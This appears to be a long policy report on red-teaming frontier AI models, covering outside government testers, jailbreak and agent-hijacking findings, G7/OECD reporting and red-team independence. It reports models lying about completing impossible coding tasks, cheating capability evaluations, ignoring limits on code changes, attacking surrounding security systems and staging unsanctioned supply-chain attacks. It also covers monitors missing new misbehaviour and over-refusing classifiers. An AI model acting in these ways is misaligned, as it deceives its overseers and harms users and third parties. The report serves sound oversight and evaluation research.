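The swap uncovered no dramatic blind spot. OpenAI says that Anthropic's findings on misuse broadly matched problems it was already working on. It found some of Anthropic's scenarios more novel, such as those on whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", which covered areas it didn't normally prioritise. The swap also doesn't show how long OpenAI took to fix the problems. By the time the companies published their results in August, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which it describes as much better at resisting misuse.

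The exercise is weak evidence about what a determined attacker would find. In one test, for example, OpenAI took hostile conversations that human red-teamers had discovered by attacking particular models and replayed the same prompts against Claude. Claude could do well on those prompts and still be vulnerable to attacks designed for it.

### Government testers in 2025

The US government's CAISI found a way to take over sessions in ChatGPT Agent after OpenAI had tested and released the product, which makes this a clearer case of a flaw that internal testing missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) explains that CAISI combined ordinary software vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacks the AI agent, and that the whole chain worked about half the time. Early access had helped CAISI's team understand how the product was built, and the team used ChatGPT Agent itself to help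 look for flaws. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

OpenAI credits the discovery to the team's mix of skills. A tester who knew only software or only language models would probably have missed the full attack. But an internal team with the same mix might have found it, so the case is better evidence that testers' expertise matters than that their employer does.

The UK's AISI examined OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave AISI unreleased prototypes, models with some guardrails removed, internal policies and the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week. AISI attacked the safeguards again each time OpenAI strengthened them.

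AISI's work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of the flaws were in the product's configuration and let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI responded by changing the product, its policy enforcement and the training of its classifiers, but it gives no repair times for individual reports. Counting every report as a failure by OpenAI's staff would be unfair, because AISI was often attacking prototypes and had help that criminals would not get. OpenAI says some of the failures would have been much harder to find without that help.

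Anthropic gave CAISI and AISI similar access to the classifiers that protect its Claude models. They could attack versions ranging from unprotected to fully protected, read about known vulnerabilities and see the classifiers' scores during an attack. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the two teams found flaws both before and after release, including several universal jailbreaks. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to one of these, because patching it alone would not have stopped similar attacks.

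### Newer cases from 2026

AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. It drew harmful answers to every malicious request that OpenAI had supplied for the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the company then updated the safeguards several times, but a configuration problem in the version it provided prevented AISI from checking the final safeguards. In separate campaigns by other outside testers, the launch version blocked every serious jailbreak that OpenAI had verified. That is good evidence about those jailbreaks, but it does not replace a retest by AISI.

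Another outside group, Apollo Research, gave GPT-5.5 an impossible programming task. The model lied about having completed it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI's own test on realistic coding work had found GPT-5.5 only slightly more misaligned than its predecessor, and nearly all of the problems were minor. Both results can be true, because an average over ordinary work can hide a failure that occurs mainly when the model is stuck.

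Claude Fable 5 caused a much bigger dispute. Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, after internal teams, the US government, AISI and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Within three days, the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed the safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one.

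Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* that the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after its withdrawal.

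Anthropic disputes that the flaw was serious. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that eight other models, some much weaker, could write the same demonstration. As a safety margin, the company had set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, and it argues that the Amazon technique got past the classifiers only for requests within that margin. If so, its own staff had missed only a small flaw. The outside testers had missed it too, so the case is weak evidence that insiders are less capable.

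An internal and an external test of GPT-6 Astra gave opposite results. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, the company built a test from the hardest tasks in the exercise those agents had been running. It added tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, pursued these opportunities in 56% of tests and Astra in none. On 28 September, less than four weeks after Astra's release, UK AISI reported that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people will install) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

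Both results can be right, because OpenAI was looking for a repeat of a known failure and AISI was looking for a different one. OpenAI had itself revised Astra's system card on 9 September to warn that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". A company naturally builds tests around its last accident, so an outside team with other concerns is a useful check.

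### Whose successes become public

These cases can't establish that outsiders are better at finding flaws. Suppose an internal team finds 95 of a system's 100 flaws and the company fixes them before release. An outside team then finds four of the remaining five. The public hears about the outsiders' four discoveries and perhaps none of the internal team's 95.

Selection also affects which outside findings are made public, because a company has less reason to describe one that it ignored or took months to fix. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote the most detailed accounts of the government tests in 2025, and both presented the tests as successful collaborations. NIST, which houses CAISI, refers readers to the companies' posts for descriptions of the improvements.

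A fair comparison would require two teams to attack the same frozen version separately, with the same access and time, and publish both lists of findings. None of the exercises above worked that way. They still show that internal testing leaves serious flaws behind, even at companies that spend heavily on it.

### Which risks an attack can reach

Better attackers would not catch everything that internal red teams miss. The Hiroshima code lists seven areas of risk, and in each of them red teams can answer only some questions by attacking a system.

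| Risk area | What an attack can show | What needs another method |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Whether someone can get forbidden help from the model | Whether a beginner could use that help: supervised studies with harmless substitute tasks |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | Whether an attacker can get the model to find or exploit vulnerabilities | How often criminals do so: monitoring of accounts and real attacks |
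| Health and safety, including tool use | Whether a trick can make an agent delete, spend or leak something | Slow harm to users: studies that follow people over months |
| Self-replication | Whether a model can escape a closed environment when told to | Whether it would try without being told: simulations and monitoring |
| Bias and privacy | Whether the model reveals private data | Whether it treats groups differently: large matched samples |
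| Democratic values and human rights | Whether the model will write disinformation | Whether people believe it and act on it: experiments and field studies |
| Chain reactions | Whether an attacker can cause the first failure | Whether the failure would spread: joint simulations and incident reports |

Red-teaming is best suited to weapons, hacking and unsafe tool use because one successful attack can matter a great deal. If an attacker can make an agent empty a bank account, the developer doesn't need to know how often this happens before fixing it.

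Red teams can miss discrimination because it may not be visible in any single output. Suppose a hiring assistant recommends 52% of applicants with one kind of name and 48% of equally qualified applicants with another. With 100 applicants in each group, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than half the time, but with 5,000 in each it almost never would. The developer therefore needs thousands of matched applications to detect the bias, and a clever attacker helps very little.

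A red-teamer can show within minutes that a model will write disinformation about an election, but the harm depends on how many people see it, whether they believe it and what they do next. UK AISI has run large experiments on how conversational models persuade people, and a large study of how people use chatbots for political information. Such research measures the effect on people, which red teams can't learn from a log of successful attacks. But an experiment in which volunteers read one message may be a poor guide to the effect of a campaign that sends millions.

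Chain reactions are the hardest to test. If hundreds of companies use the same model to manage their stock, one false report of a shortage could make them all place emergency orders at once. A red team can plant the report in its own company's system and see how the model responds, but it can't observe the other companies' systems, their suppliers or the resulting rise in prices. Regulators or industry bodies would have to organise a test across companies, and incident reports would still be necessary afterwards.

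### Failures that nobody provokes

Red-teamers deliberately choose unusual prompts, so their results don't show how often a system goes wrong in ordinary use. OpenAI tried to estimate this before it released GPT-5.5. It took real conversations with GPT-5.4, removed details that could identify the users, and had GPT-5.5 write the final reply. An automated system then labelled the replies. OpenAI estimated that about 0.056% of replies might break its harassment policy without other safeguards. OpenAI cautions that the method is experimental and that some of its estimates are significantly biased.

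A similar replay of OpenAI's internal coding work revealed problems that didn't involve an attacker. Compared with GPT-5.4, the new model more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what code it could change, and took action when the user had only asked a question. Most of these failures were minor, but a team that worked only on jailbreaks could easily have missed them.

Monitoring can also miss new kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI tested whether its monitor would notice an unfamiliar kind by removing the matching description from the monitor's instructions and running it again. The monitor rates severity from 0 to 4, and OpenAI's staff mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4. Of the cases it had previously rated 3, the monitor still rated 95% at 2 or higher, but it rated fewer than half at 3. Staff could therefore have missed a new kind of serious failure even though the monitor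 had flagged it. OpenAI says it is building further stages to flag unusual cases with lower ratings for people to review.

Tests before release have also become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly recognise tests and exploit loopholes in them. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. An agent can cheat by getting the right answer without doing the task, which makes it look more capable than it is.

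Drawing on the same international report, Tiedrich (2026) writes in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* that evaluations often fail to predict how a system will perform in the real world. Test scores can be inflated, and a test environment can differ too much from the one where people will use the system. An assistant that behaves well in a tidy mailbox with 50 messages might behave differently in one with 80,000 messages, several languages and ten years of forwarded attachments.

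The 2025 edition of the international report covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but the 2026 edition concentrates on risks from the most capable systems. Bengio and colleagues explain that they narrowed the scope partly to complement other work, including a United Nations scientific panel. That division of labour is reasonable, but a developer that took its testing priorities from the 2026 report alone would neglect discrimination and privacy, which the Hiroshima code includes.

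### The charge of security theatre

Security theatre is visible protection that does little to make people safer. Feffer and Sinha apply the phrase to claims that red-teaming can deal with every risk. Their review also finds no settled answer to what "red-teaming" means, what role it could play in regulation, or how it relates to the older practice in cybersecurity.

The criticism is most persuasive when applied to public promises. A vague claim of red-teaming may reassure customers and may persuade a legislator that a stricter rule is unnecessary. Red-teaming could then do harm even if every exercise found a few real flaws, because it would take the place of a better safeguard.

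Two years after that review, companies still had no common way of judging a finding. Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that the industry had no consensus on how to describe a jailbreak's severity. The lack of one made the Fable 5 dispute harder to settle, since the government and the company could look at the same bypass and reach opposite conclusions about whether to withdraw the product. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has started work on a shared scale. Its current proposal has four criteria:

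- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available
- how many different harmful tasks it works for
- how little skill and effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily someone could learn the technique

The scale would make individual findings easier to compare, but it was designed for jailbreaks and would be of little use for a biased hiring tool. It also doesn't measure how thoroughly a company searched, which is a large part of the theatre problem.

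Feffer and Sinha accept that companies may use red-teaming effectively in private, along with other methods. But the evidence supports what they say about its limits, since no amount of jailbreaking would have measured the four-point gap in the hiring example.

### Testing the model and missing the system

Majumdar and colleagues argue that AI red teams concentrate on flaws in the model and overlook the product around it, the people who use it and the society it affects. They think red-teaming should start before there is a system to attack and continue through seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement.

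At the first stage, the team would ask whether the system is worth building, who might suffer if the project succeeded, and how the system could work as intended and still fail commercially or socially. At the design stage, it would ask how users might come to rely on the system too much, and whether anyone could see and stop a failure. For example, a homework assistant that refused every forbidden request would get an excellent result from testers who attack only the finished model, but it could still leave pupils unable to write an essay without it.

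Majumdar and colleagues also want red teams to examine the developer's own organisation, including its incentives. For example, paying product managers for launching on time creates a risk that testers won't find by prompting the model. Few companies would welcome an internal team doing this, and its findings would be harder to verify than a jailbreak. Some of the work overlaps with ordinary risk management, so calling it red-teaming may add to the confusion that Feffer and Sinha describe.

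The technical half of this criticism has good support. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent depended on software flaws as well as the agent, and some of AISI's findings came from the product's configuration. A test of the model alone would have missed both. But some internal teams test more than the model. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* describes Microsoft's red team as aiming to imitate real attacks on complete systems, which it has done for more than 100 products. OpenAI and Anthropic also attack their browser agents with hostile emails and web pages.

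Social harms are harder for internal red teams to find than technical flaws. Even a thorough attack on a complete product tests only the product, and overreliance or a slow loss of skills would appear only after people had used it for some time. Majumdar and colleagues therefore call for continuous monitoring after release. They regard red-teaming as "a small part" of the tools that AI safety needs.

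### What a partial search achieves

An incomplete search for flaws can still help developers fix real ones. OpenAI trained Astra against its automated red-teamer, and Astra then resisted 99.79% of prompt injections on an internal test, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 18. The test used the same family of attackers as the training, but OpenAI also found that Astra resisted jailbreaks better than earlier models when the attackers were quite different from those in its training.

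The government exercises provide some outside confirmation. By the end of its work with OpenAI in 2025, AISI judged the full set of biological safeguards to be substantially stronger. It could still find universal attacks, but they required sophisticated techniques and triggered many warnings during development. A criminal trying to develop such an attack would probably lose their account before finishing. People inside and outside OpenAI produced this improvement together.

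Fixing some flaws helps even though an attacker needs only one, because the remaining attacks often take more time, skill and money than those the developer has blocked. The extra difficulty is enough to stop some attackers and gives the developer more chances to notice the others. This argument is weaker for a model with public weights, because an attacker can work on a private copy for months without setting off any warning.

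Bengio and colleagues describe another use for an incomplete result. In 2025, several companies could not rule out through testing that their new models would help beginners develop biological weapons, so they released the models with additional safeguards.

A fix can cause extra refusals, which are harder to justify when the flaw was minor. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and the company says the technique it was meant to stop gave attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. A red team that reports every bypass as an emergency will push its employer towards many such fixes, and some of them will harm users more than they help.

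## Does anyone check what developers report under the G7 code?

Nobody routinely checks whether the reports are true. The OECD checks that a company is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has supplied working links. It then publishes the answers unchanged. Two groups of researchers have looked more closely, one at the reports and the other at similar promises companies made to the White House, but both relied heavily on what the companies chose to publish.

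### The questions about testing

The first version of the reporting framework, from February 2025, has 39 questions under seven themes: finding risks, managing risks and security, public reporting, governance and incidents, labelling AI-generated content, safety research, and benefits to society. Five of the questions in OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* bear on red-teaming. Companies have to explain:

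- how they test a system, "(e.g., red-teaming)", to decide whether it is fit to leave the development stage
- whether they use "external independent expertise" to find and assess risks, and how
- how test results affect what they do about a risk
- when they test in secure environments, "if at all"
- whether their public documents include the results of red-teaming or other tests

Red-teaming appears in the OECD's reporting form only as an example, as it does in the code. The OECD has no separate question about a developer's own red team, and it doesn't ask how many people attacked the system, how long they had or who could have stopped the release. At the end of the form, the developer ticks a box to confirm that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge.

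The OECD launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. According to OECD (2026), the new version distinguishes between companies that develop models, those that build applications and those that use them, so that each can focus on the questions relevant to it. It also covers AI agents. OECD's *Inside AI risk management* explains that several questions now combine tick-boxes with written answers, which lets readers count how many organisations report a practice.

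Tick-boxes make reports easier to compare, but they can hide large differences. A company that ticks the box for adversarial testing may have a permanent team or may have hired one contractor for a week, and a reader needs the written answer to tell which.

Some of the companies that file reports also helped to design the questions. SecurityBrief Asia reports that Microsoft contributed to an informal OECD-led task force that worked on version 2.0. Companies' advice is useful because they know which questions they can answer without exposing a weakness to attackers, but they also have an interest in questions that are easy to answer well.

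### What the OECD checks

The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* lists three checks, on eligibility, completeness and links, and states that OECD staff will not "assess or verify the substance of submissions". A disclaimer on the page where the OECD publishes the reports makes each company solely responsible for the accuracy of its report.

Companies that commit to the code and complete the questionnaire appear with their logos under the "HAIP Brand" (HAIP stands for Hiroshima AI Process). The OECD warns that a listing does not endorse a company's practices or certify that the company complies with the code. A customer who sees only the logo could easily mistake it for an endorsement or certification.

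The OECD can request supporting information, which it won't publish. It can also remove a company from the list for failing to report for more than a year, giving inaccurate information or acting in a way that conflicts with its report. A company that claimed to red-team every model and then skipped one could be removed on that last ground.

But the OECD doesn't examine the substance of reports, so it would probably need an employee, a journalist or a regulator to reveal the problem first. And a company that was removed would lose only its listing, whereas in California a false statement about catastrophic risk can lead to a fine.

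### Who has filed

The OECD published 25 reports in 2025. It received another 31 between June and September 2026, which it published together on 2 October, and added four more in November. Its table of reports shows a mixed record among large AI developers:

| Reports by the end of November 2026 | Developers |
|---|---|
| Both years | Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and, apparently, Google |
| 2026 only | Cohere |
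| 2025 only | AI21, Amazon, Preferred Networks, SoftBank |
| Neither year | Meta, Mistral AI, Nvidia, xAI |

Counting Google, 16 of the 25 organisations from 2025 filed again, and 15 of the 31 reports published in October came from newcomers. Many participants are far from the frontier of AI, including RATP, which runs public transport in Paris, and a preparatory school in South Korea. Version 2.0 was meant to attract a wider range of organisations, and in that respect it succeeded. But this makes the number of reports a poor measure of how many developers of advanced AI are taking part.

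Pledges are a poor measure too. When the OECD launched version 2.0, it listed more than 50 organisations that had promised to complete a report. Fewer than half had done so by the end of November. Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those that had not, while Anthropic had filed without being on the list. Organisations that missed the end of November can still be included in the OECD's next full analysis, which will cover reports submitted by 15 January 2027. The OECD had originally encouraged companies to file by 1 September.

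### Four answers to the same question

In April 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all answered the question on testing, but their answers differed so much that a reader could hardly compare them.

Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) refers readers to a section of the company's website called "Internal and External Risk Assessments" instead of describing any red-teaming in its answer. Most of its other answers also point to the website. Asked whether it publishes red-team results, Anthropic answered that all the information listed in the question was publicly available, and mentioned its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

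A company can change its website after filing. Anthropic's answers refer to the *Voluntary commitments* part of its site, which now explains how the company complies with California's SB 53. That law took effect in January 2026, so a reader who follows the reference today will not see the page as it was in April 2025. The OECD checks that links open, but that would not detect a change in the page's content.

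OpenAI gives a fuller answer in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), where it says it uses both human and automated red-teaming. Its main example is GPT-4o, for which it worked with more than 100 external red-teamers who together spoke 45 languages and had access to successive versions for several months. It also names the American and British government institutes and two outside evaluators, METR and Apollo. Elsewhere, OpenAI describes working with the security firm SpecterOps to continuously attack its own corporate, cloud and production systems. In its answer on testing, OpenAI writes much more about outsiders than about its own staff, and it doesn't say how many flaws were found or fixed.

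Google's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes its internal teams more clearly. An AI Red Team imitates attackers who target AI systems, and a Content Adversarial Red Team looks for weaknesses before a product's launch. Google also trains AI agents to find vulnerabilities in other AI systems. For Gemini 1.5, outside groups designed their own tests, some working full-time and others one or two days a week. They reported their results to Google, but Google doesn't say in its answer whether they were free to publish them.

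Microsoft gave the most useful answer for customers. According to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a central AI Red Team, independent of the product teams, attacks the models and products that Microsoft classes as high-risk. The teams that develop the other products generally do the manual red-teaming themselves, and Microsoft reviews their work before launch. Microsoft could have given an impressive answer without disclosing this, but the detail lets a business that buys one of those other products know that its developers probably tested their own work.

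Microsoft has since expanded its outside testing. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), which is separate from the G7 filing, announces an External Red Team Alliance with 18 universities on six continents.

### What the OECD concluded

The OECD's own analysis of the first round was favourable. OECD (2025) announced that many organisations were developing more sophisticated ways to evaluate and reduce risks, including adversarial testing and AI tools that help explain a model's behaviour. Larger technology firms tended to have more advanced practices. The full analysis, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, covers 20 organisations and presents its findings as preliminary.

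The OECD can reliably tell from these reports what companies claim to do, but it is harder to tell whether their testing improved. The first round had no earlier reports to compare with, and nobody had verified the answers. A large company's report may also look stronger because its practices are better or because it has more staff to describe them.

Version 2.0 allows more precise figures, at least for AI agents. The OECD's *Governing agentic AI* reports that 26 of the 31 organisations build or deploy agents. Twenty of those 26 described specific practices for identifying agents' risks. Only eight described assessing the whole system, including the tools an agent can use, the data it can read and the other systems it connects to.

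That last figure matters for red-teaming because a company that assesses only the model could miss attacks like the hostile emails that fooled Anthropic's and OpenAI's browser agents. Some of the other 18 organisations may assess the whole system without having mentioned it, so the figure may understate how many do.

### Why the reports are hard to compare

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation Brookings Institution, examined the first 24 reports. It also collected 110 survey responses from researchers, companies, policymakers and public-interest groups, and included interviews with some of the people involved.

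Researchers found that letting companies choose how to answer attracted a wide range of participants but made their reports hard to compare. The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten also covered particular models, and one focused on specific models. Some organisations wrote as AI developers and others as AI users. Bogen and colleagues list a 23-page report from Amazon and a 10-page one from ABEJA, a medium-sized Japanese company, but length alone doesn't show which company tests its systems better.

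About a third of the reports used links heavily. Some companies used them to add detail, and others used them instead of answering. Bogen and colleagues noticed that companies under intense public scrutiny, which had the staff to give detailed answers, sometimes gave less detail than smaller ones.

Organisations described their red-teaming programmes but rarely included figures such as error rates or benchmark results. Most also did not distinguish current practices from those they were planning or still trying out, so a reader could mistake a planned red team for an existing one.

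Bogen and colleagues blame the questions as well as the companies, because many questions take the form "Does your organization do X?", which invites a general yes. They suggest follow-up questions, such as whether safety teams are independent of product teams and who makes the decision when a risk is high. They also recommend examples of good answers and more use of numbers. Version 2.0 includes some of what they wanted, such as a mix of structured and open questions and a distinction between developers and deployers.

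Numbers would help only if companies also explained how they got them, since success rates from different companies are rarely comparable. For red-teaming, a few facts would probably be more useful than a single score, such as how long the team worked and how many serious flaws were still unfixed at release.

### Scoring the White House promises

The voluntary commitments that AI companies made to the White House from July 2023 onward have had a stricter test. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed. It divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own public documents showed it had met by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, scored lowest,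 at 13%.

For red-teaming, the average was only 35%. This commitment had three indicators: internal red-teaming, external red-teaming, and coverage of all the risks the White House had listed. The table shows the results alongside the companies' participation in the G7 framework.

| Company | Internal red-teaming | External red-teaming | All listed risks | G7 report by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
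| Anthropic, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta, Nvidia | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Amazon, Microsoft | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Scale AI, Stability AI | No | Yes | No | No |
| Salesforce | No | No | No | Yes |
| Adobe, Apple, IBM, Inflection, Palantir | No | No | No | No |

Seven of the 16 companies got the point for internal red-teaming and eight for external. Whether a company has filed a G7 report is a poor predictor of these scores. Meta and Nvidia had published evidence of both kinds of red-teaming but have never filed, while Salesforce has filed twice but scored zero on red-teaming.

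A "No" means that Wang and colleagues did not find enough public evidence, so a company may have red-teamed its models without publishing the details. Most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything. A "Yes" is based on the company's own account, because the researchers deliberately left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. The scores are also two years old. The researchers checked whether companies had backed up their promises in public, which is more than the OECD does, but they could not check how good the testing was.

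Scoring also involved a lot of judgement. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues. The average for the protection of model weights, the commitment with the worst results, is 17% in the published paper's abstract but 23% in its detailed results. The difference comes from Palantir, which has full marks in the results table but zero in the text.

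Still, Wang and colleagues caught some claims that would have passed the OECD's checks. Salesforce, for example, cited its bug bounty as evidence that it rewarded people for finding flaws in AI systems, but didn't say that the bounty covered its AI systems. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing beyond public disclosure.

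Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be specific, suited to the companies that make them and publicly verifiable. They suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, explaining what they did about each part of it. The G7 framework provides similar reporting, but without the verification. Wang and colleagues also praise Anthropic for a web page that matches each of its promises to what it has done. Such a page helps someone studying one company, although references to it made Anthropic's G7 report hard to compare with others.

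### The case for voluntary reporting

Supporters of the framework argue that companies benefit from writing the reports, even if nobody checks them. Bogen and colleagues found that writing a report can help a company clarify who is responsible for what, notice gaps and bring its policies together. This is plausible, especially for a small company that has never written down how it tests its systems, since whoever writes the report will at least learn whether the company does any red-teaming.

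The OECD's *HAIP is transforming transparency from a compliance burden to a competitive advantage* presents Salesforce's view that the framework can make AI governance less fragmented and help companies compete on openness. A business choosing between two suppliers could compare their reports, so the supplier with better testing would have a commercial reason to reveal more.

For that to work, buyers must be able to tell a good report from a bad one. Bogen and colleagues point out that companies with strong practices gain little if outsiders can't see the difference, and that companies with weak practices may resist closer comparison. University of Tokyo researchers met objections to their proposal for ranking or scoring the reports when they interviewed 11 of the early participants. Many potential readers also know little about the framework. About half of those who answered the Brookings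 survey had heard of it but didn't know it in detail.

Voluntary reporting can reach companies that no law covers. Most of the organisations that filed have no legal duty to red-team, and a demanding audit might have kept many of them away. Sixteen of the first 25 filed again, which suggests that they found the reports worth the effort. But voluntary reporting also lets some of the most important developers stay out. Even among the 17 organisations on the task force that helped to develop the original framework, fewer than half had filed a report by the time of the Brookings study.

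There is little evidence so far that reporting leads to better red-teaming. In the White House study, the first seven companies to sign scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that signed two months later. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the researchers scored them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' practices already fitted the commitments better, so signing may have changed very little. To find out whether the G7 reports change anything, someone would need to compare how companies tested their systems before and after they filed.

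Bogen and colleagues propose a modest improvement that would keep the framework voluntary. Companies would state which parts of their report an independent auditor had examined, who did the work, when, and what they found. A company could still file without an audit, but its customers would know that no independent auditor had checked its account of how it tests its systems.

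## Can a developer's own red team be independent enough?

A developer's own red team can be independent enough to find serious flaws and, if the company gives it the power, to delay a release. But it cannot vouch for the system to the public, because the developer pays it and usually decides what it may publish. Hiring outsiders only partly solves this problem, since many of them work under terms the developer sets.

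### Four kinds of independence

A tester's independence depends on who pays, who sets the scope, who can delay a release and who may publish. A tester can be independent in some of these respects but not others.

The developer pays its own red-teamers, and at many AI companies they also hold shares that may rise after a successful launch. Even if nobody tells them to go easy, a tester who knows that one more critical finding will make colleagues miss their launch date may stop testing a day early, or rate the flaw as high instead of critical. An outside firm that hopes for another contract has a weaker version of the same incentive.

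Scope covers what the testers may attack, with what access and for how long. A company can get a clean result from honest testers by giving them only the parts of a system it has already fixed. This can happen without bad intent, since people tend to ask about the risks they already know. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has published four areas and seven principles it wants outside assessors to follow. Such a list helps assessors prepare, but it may lead them to neglect whatever it leaves out.

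A tester who cannot delay a release can only give advice, though this power is a matter of authority more than independence. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies, recommends that OpenAI end its leaders' ability to override the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations. The index also finds that it is unclear which body at Google DeepMind, if any, could stop a release against the executives' wishes.

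Control over publication matters most to people outside the company. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, AI companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. An outside group can therefore reach its own conclusions but still need a company's permission to publish some of the evidence.

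The table shows how common arrangements compare. Individual contracts differ.

| Tester | Who pays? | Who sets the scope? | Can the tester delay a release? | Who decides what to publish? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal red team | Developer | Developer | Only if the developer allows it | Developer |
| Hired outside firm | Developer | Usually the developer | Rarely | Usually the developer |
| Independent researcher | A university, a funder or nobody | Researcher | No | Researcher, at some legal risk |
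| Government body with a voluntary agreement | Taxpayers | Both, by agreement | No | Depends on the agreement |

A developer could change its own rules to give its internal red team a veto, let the team choose its targets, and let it publish a summary that no executive has edited. But the developer would still employ the team and could later withdraw any of these freedoms.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

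On 1 October 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to investigate independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager.

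The three gave different accounts of the reasons OpenAI gave for firing them. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI told Korbak the reason was "the way I communicated with METR", but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Korbak says that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni says that in the exit call OpenAI complained that Balesni had talked too much with outside safety organisations and implied that Balesni had leaked company secrets, which Balesni denies. Wang says the stated reason was opening an executive's email. Wang had been given access to the inbox for recruiting work and says that the IT department did not act on a request to remove that access.

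OpenAI says an investigation found that the three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. The company also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). An internal memo agreed "strongly" with the recommendations in a letter the three had written, including that OpenAI keep working with outside evaluators. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, and METR declined to comment.

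This public record doesn't show that OpenAI punished anyone for raising a safety concern or suppressed a red-team finding. A company may have good reasons to dismiss staff who mishandle secrets, and it often can't give details without revealing the secrets or exposing the employees. One fear expressed in the letter was that OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR, but the company announced further work with METR six weeks later.

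The case does show how much an employer controls. OpenAI alone decided whether its employees' dealings with an outside investigator were part of their job or a breach of trust, and nobody outside the company can check its decision. Even if all three dismissals were justified, colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations are safe, and some may stop responding to evaluators. A developer could reduce this effect by writing down what staff may tell outside evaluators and letting an accused employee appeal to someone outside management.

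### A reporting line to the board

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, proposed using internal auditors to protect internal scrutiny from executives' influence. Internal auditors are employees who examine whether a company's risk management works. They are independent of senior management and report to the board of directors, usually through its audit committee. Banks and other large companies have had them for decades.

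Schuett draws on the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors. The first line is the people who build and run a product and manage its risks. Specialists in the second line advise and challenge them, and internal auditors form the third. A red team that attacks models before release fits best in the second line. The auditors would leave the attacks to the red team and check whether it got the access it asked for, whether a manager had changed any severity ratings, and what happened to the findings that nobody fixed.

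At the fictional travel company, the head of security overruled the product owner on the severity of the hotel-payment flaw. If the product owner had been more senior, the flaw might have shipped with a "high" rating, and the board would never have heard about the argument. An internal auditor who reads the log could tell the board about such a dispute, and a tester who felt under pressure could go to the auditor.

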